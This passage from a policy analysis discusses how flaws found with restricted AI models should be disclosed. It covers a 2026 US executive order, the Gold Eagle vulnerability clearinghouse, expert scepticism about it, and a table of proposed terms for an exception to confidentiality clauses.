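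Hashes could also reduce the rush to publish that Akamai complained about. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery could publish a hash immediately and the details after the patch. Partners could do the same, although a hospital's lawyers might not want dated proof that the hospital knew about a flaw. Hashes don't help the small hospital, because it cannot tell from a hash which software has the flaw.

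### The US clearinghouse

A central clearinghouse could take over much of the work of checking findings and deciding whom to tell. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form one with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software flaws, check that the flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

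Companies choose whether to take part. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balanced innovation and safety well.

A separate part of the order, on access to models, has its own nondisclosure terms. Developers may choose to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order leaves those requirements to a later framework. They are probably meant to protect the developer's technology, but the order does not settle how findings should be handled. If government testers found the flaw in the imaging software during those 30 days,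 they might not know whether they could tell the maintainer. The framework needs an explicit exception for such flaws, just as a partner's contract does.

The order also leaves open what developers should do with results about the model itself. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS calls for clear expectations about how developers must act on the government's findings before releasing a model more widely.

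The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already taking in reports. Officials would not name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), but said the clearinghouse would use restricted models, including Mythos, to look for flaws (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Some of its own findings could therefore depend on what a developer's contract allows.

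In August CISA introduced software for Gold Eagle that collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then become cases in VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, stresses that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes. The large hospital can still report a flaw directly to the maintainer.

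Most of what the government has described about the clearinghouse concerns incoming reports. In July, a senior official said administrators were still creating a system to send findings out without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Community banks and small hospitals need that outgoing system most. The American Bankers Association wants the clearinghouse to share confirmed flaws and mitigations with banks of every size, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026).

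Gold Eagle raises the same question about confidentiality as Glasswing. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the launch announcement did not explain how long findings would stay among participants, or whether participants could share them with customers and other outsiders. No public answer seems to have appeared since.

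Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about whether Gold Eagle is needed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw value in a body that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC lacked the analysts to do this, and that reports could wait weeks or months without more funding. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, who could steal from one place what they would otherwise have to collect from more than a thousand projects and companies.

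Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor thought the private sector was already doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have each started a coordination project. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, doubted that people would report flaws to the government first, but thought the government could do a lot of good by telling organisations what to do. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, but sending out advice would need far fewer analysts than checking every report, and the advice could leave out the details that make a central store dangerous.

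Gold Eagle may also lose its legal basis if the 2015 information-sharing law lapses. The senior official who briefed The Record said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

### Terms for a workable carve-out

A programme that keeps a confidentiality clause could add an exception with six main terms. Each term has a weakness that the drafters would have to accept or limit. The time periods in the table are suggestions, except the 30 days after a patch, which follows Anthropic's policy.

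| Subject | What the term would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's own systems | The developer and other partners keep the partner's code, network and weaknesses secret, but the partner may disclose them | A software company could claim that every flaw in its products is its own data |
| Recipients | The partner may tell the maintainer, other users of the software, ISACs and coordinators such as CERT/CC | The partner may not know who uses the software, and any recipient could leak |
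| Timing | The maintainer hears first, other users may get a mitigation after seven days, and full detail waits until 30 days after a patch | If there is no mitigation, users may wait months for help |
| Urgent warnings | The partner may warn users at once if attackers are trying to exploit the flaw or the details have leaked | Early signs of an attack can be misleading |
| Regulators | The partner may inform the authorities that supervise it at any time, without telling the developer | The authorities may not warn anyone else |
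| Disputes | An independent coordinator decides within two working days, and silence counts as permission | The coordinator may be too busy to examine the case |

To stop a software company from making that claim, the first term should exclude flaws that the large hospital finds in another partner's product, which the rules for shared software would cover instead. The seller is the maintainer in that case, so it would still hear about the flaw first and have a week before other users could hear about it.

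The timing term works best for flaws like the one in the imaging software, where switching off a feature blocks the attack. If no mitigation exists, an early warning mostly increases the risk of a leak, so the partner should normally tell only the maintainer and perhaps a coordinator until a patch is ready. A partner that wants to warn others sooner could use the dispute route.

The difficulty with urgent warnings is deciding how much evidence to require. CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, three days after CrowdStrike reported seeing only failed attempts. A confidentiality exception that required proof of a successful attack would have kept partners silent during millions of attempts. Credible evidence of attempts is a better test. It will cause some false alarms, but a hospital that switches off an import feature unnecessarily can switch it back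 on.

The term that allows a partner to share findings with regulators should name the authorities that supervise that partner, because permission to tell any government would include governments that might use the flaw themselves. Naming the authorities cannot remove that risk completely, because some countries, such as China, require flaws to be reported to the government.

The dispute route depends on a coordinator that both sides trust, and CERT/CC is the obvious candidate in the United States. If it has too few analysts, most disputed warnings will go out unexamined after two days. That is risky for the worst flaws, but treating the coordinator's silence as refusal would let a backlog block every warning. The carve-out should also forbid the developer from suspending a partner for a disclosure that followed the terms. A partner would find this hard to enforce, because the developer could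 usually cite another security reason for ending its access.
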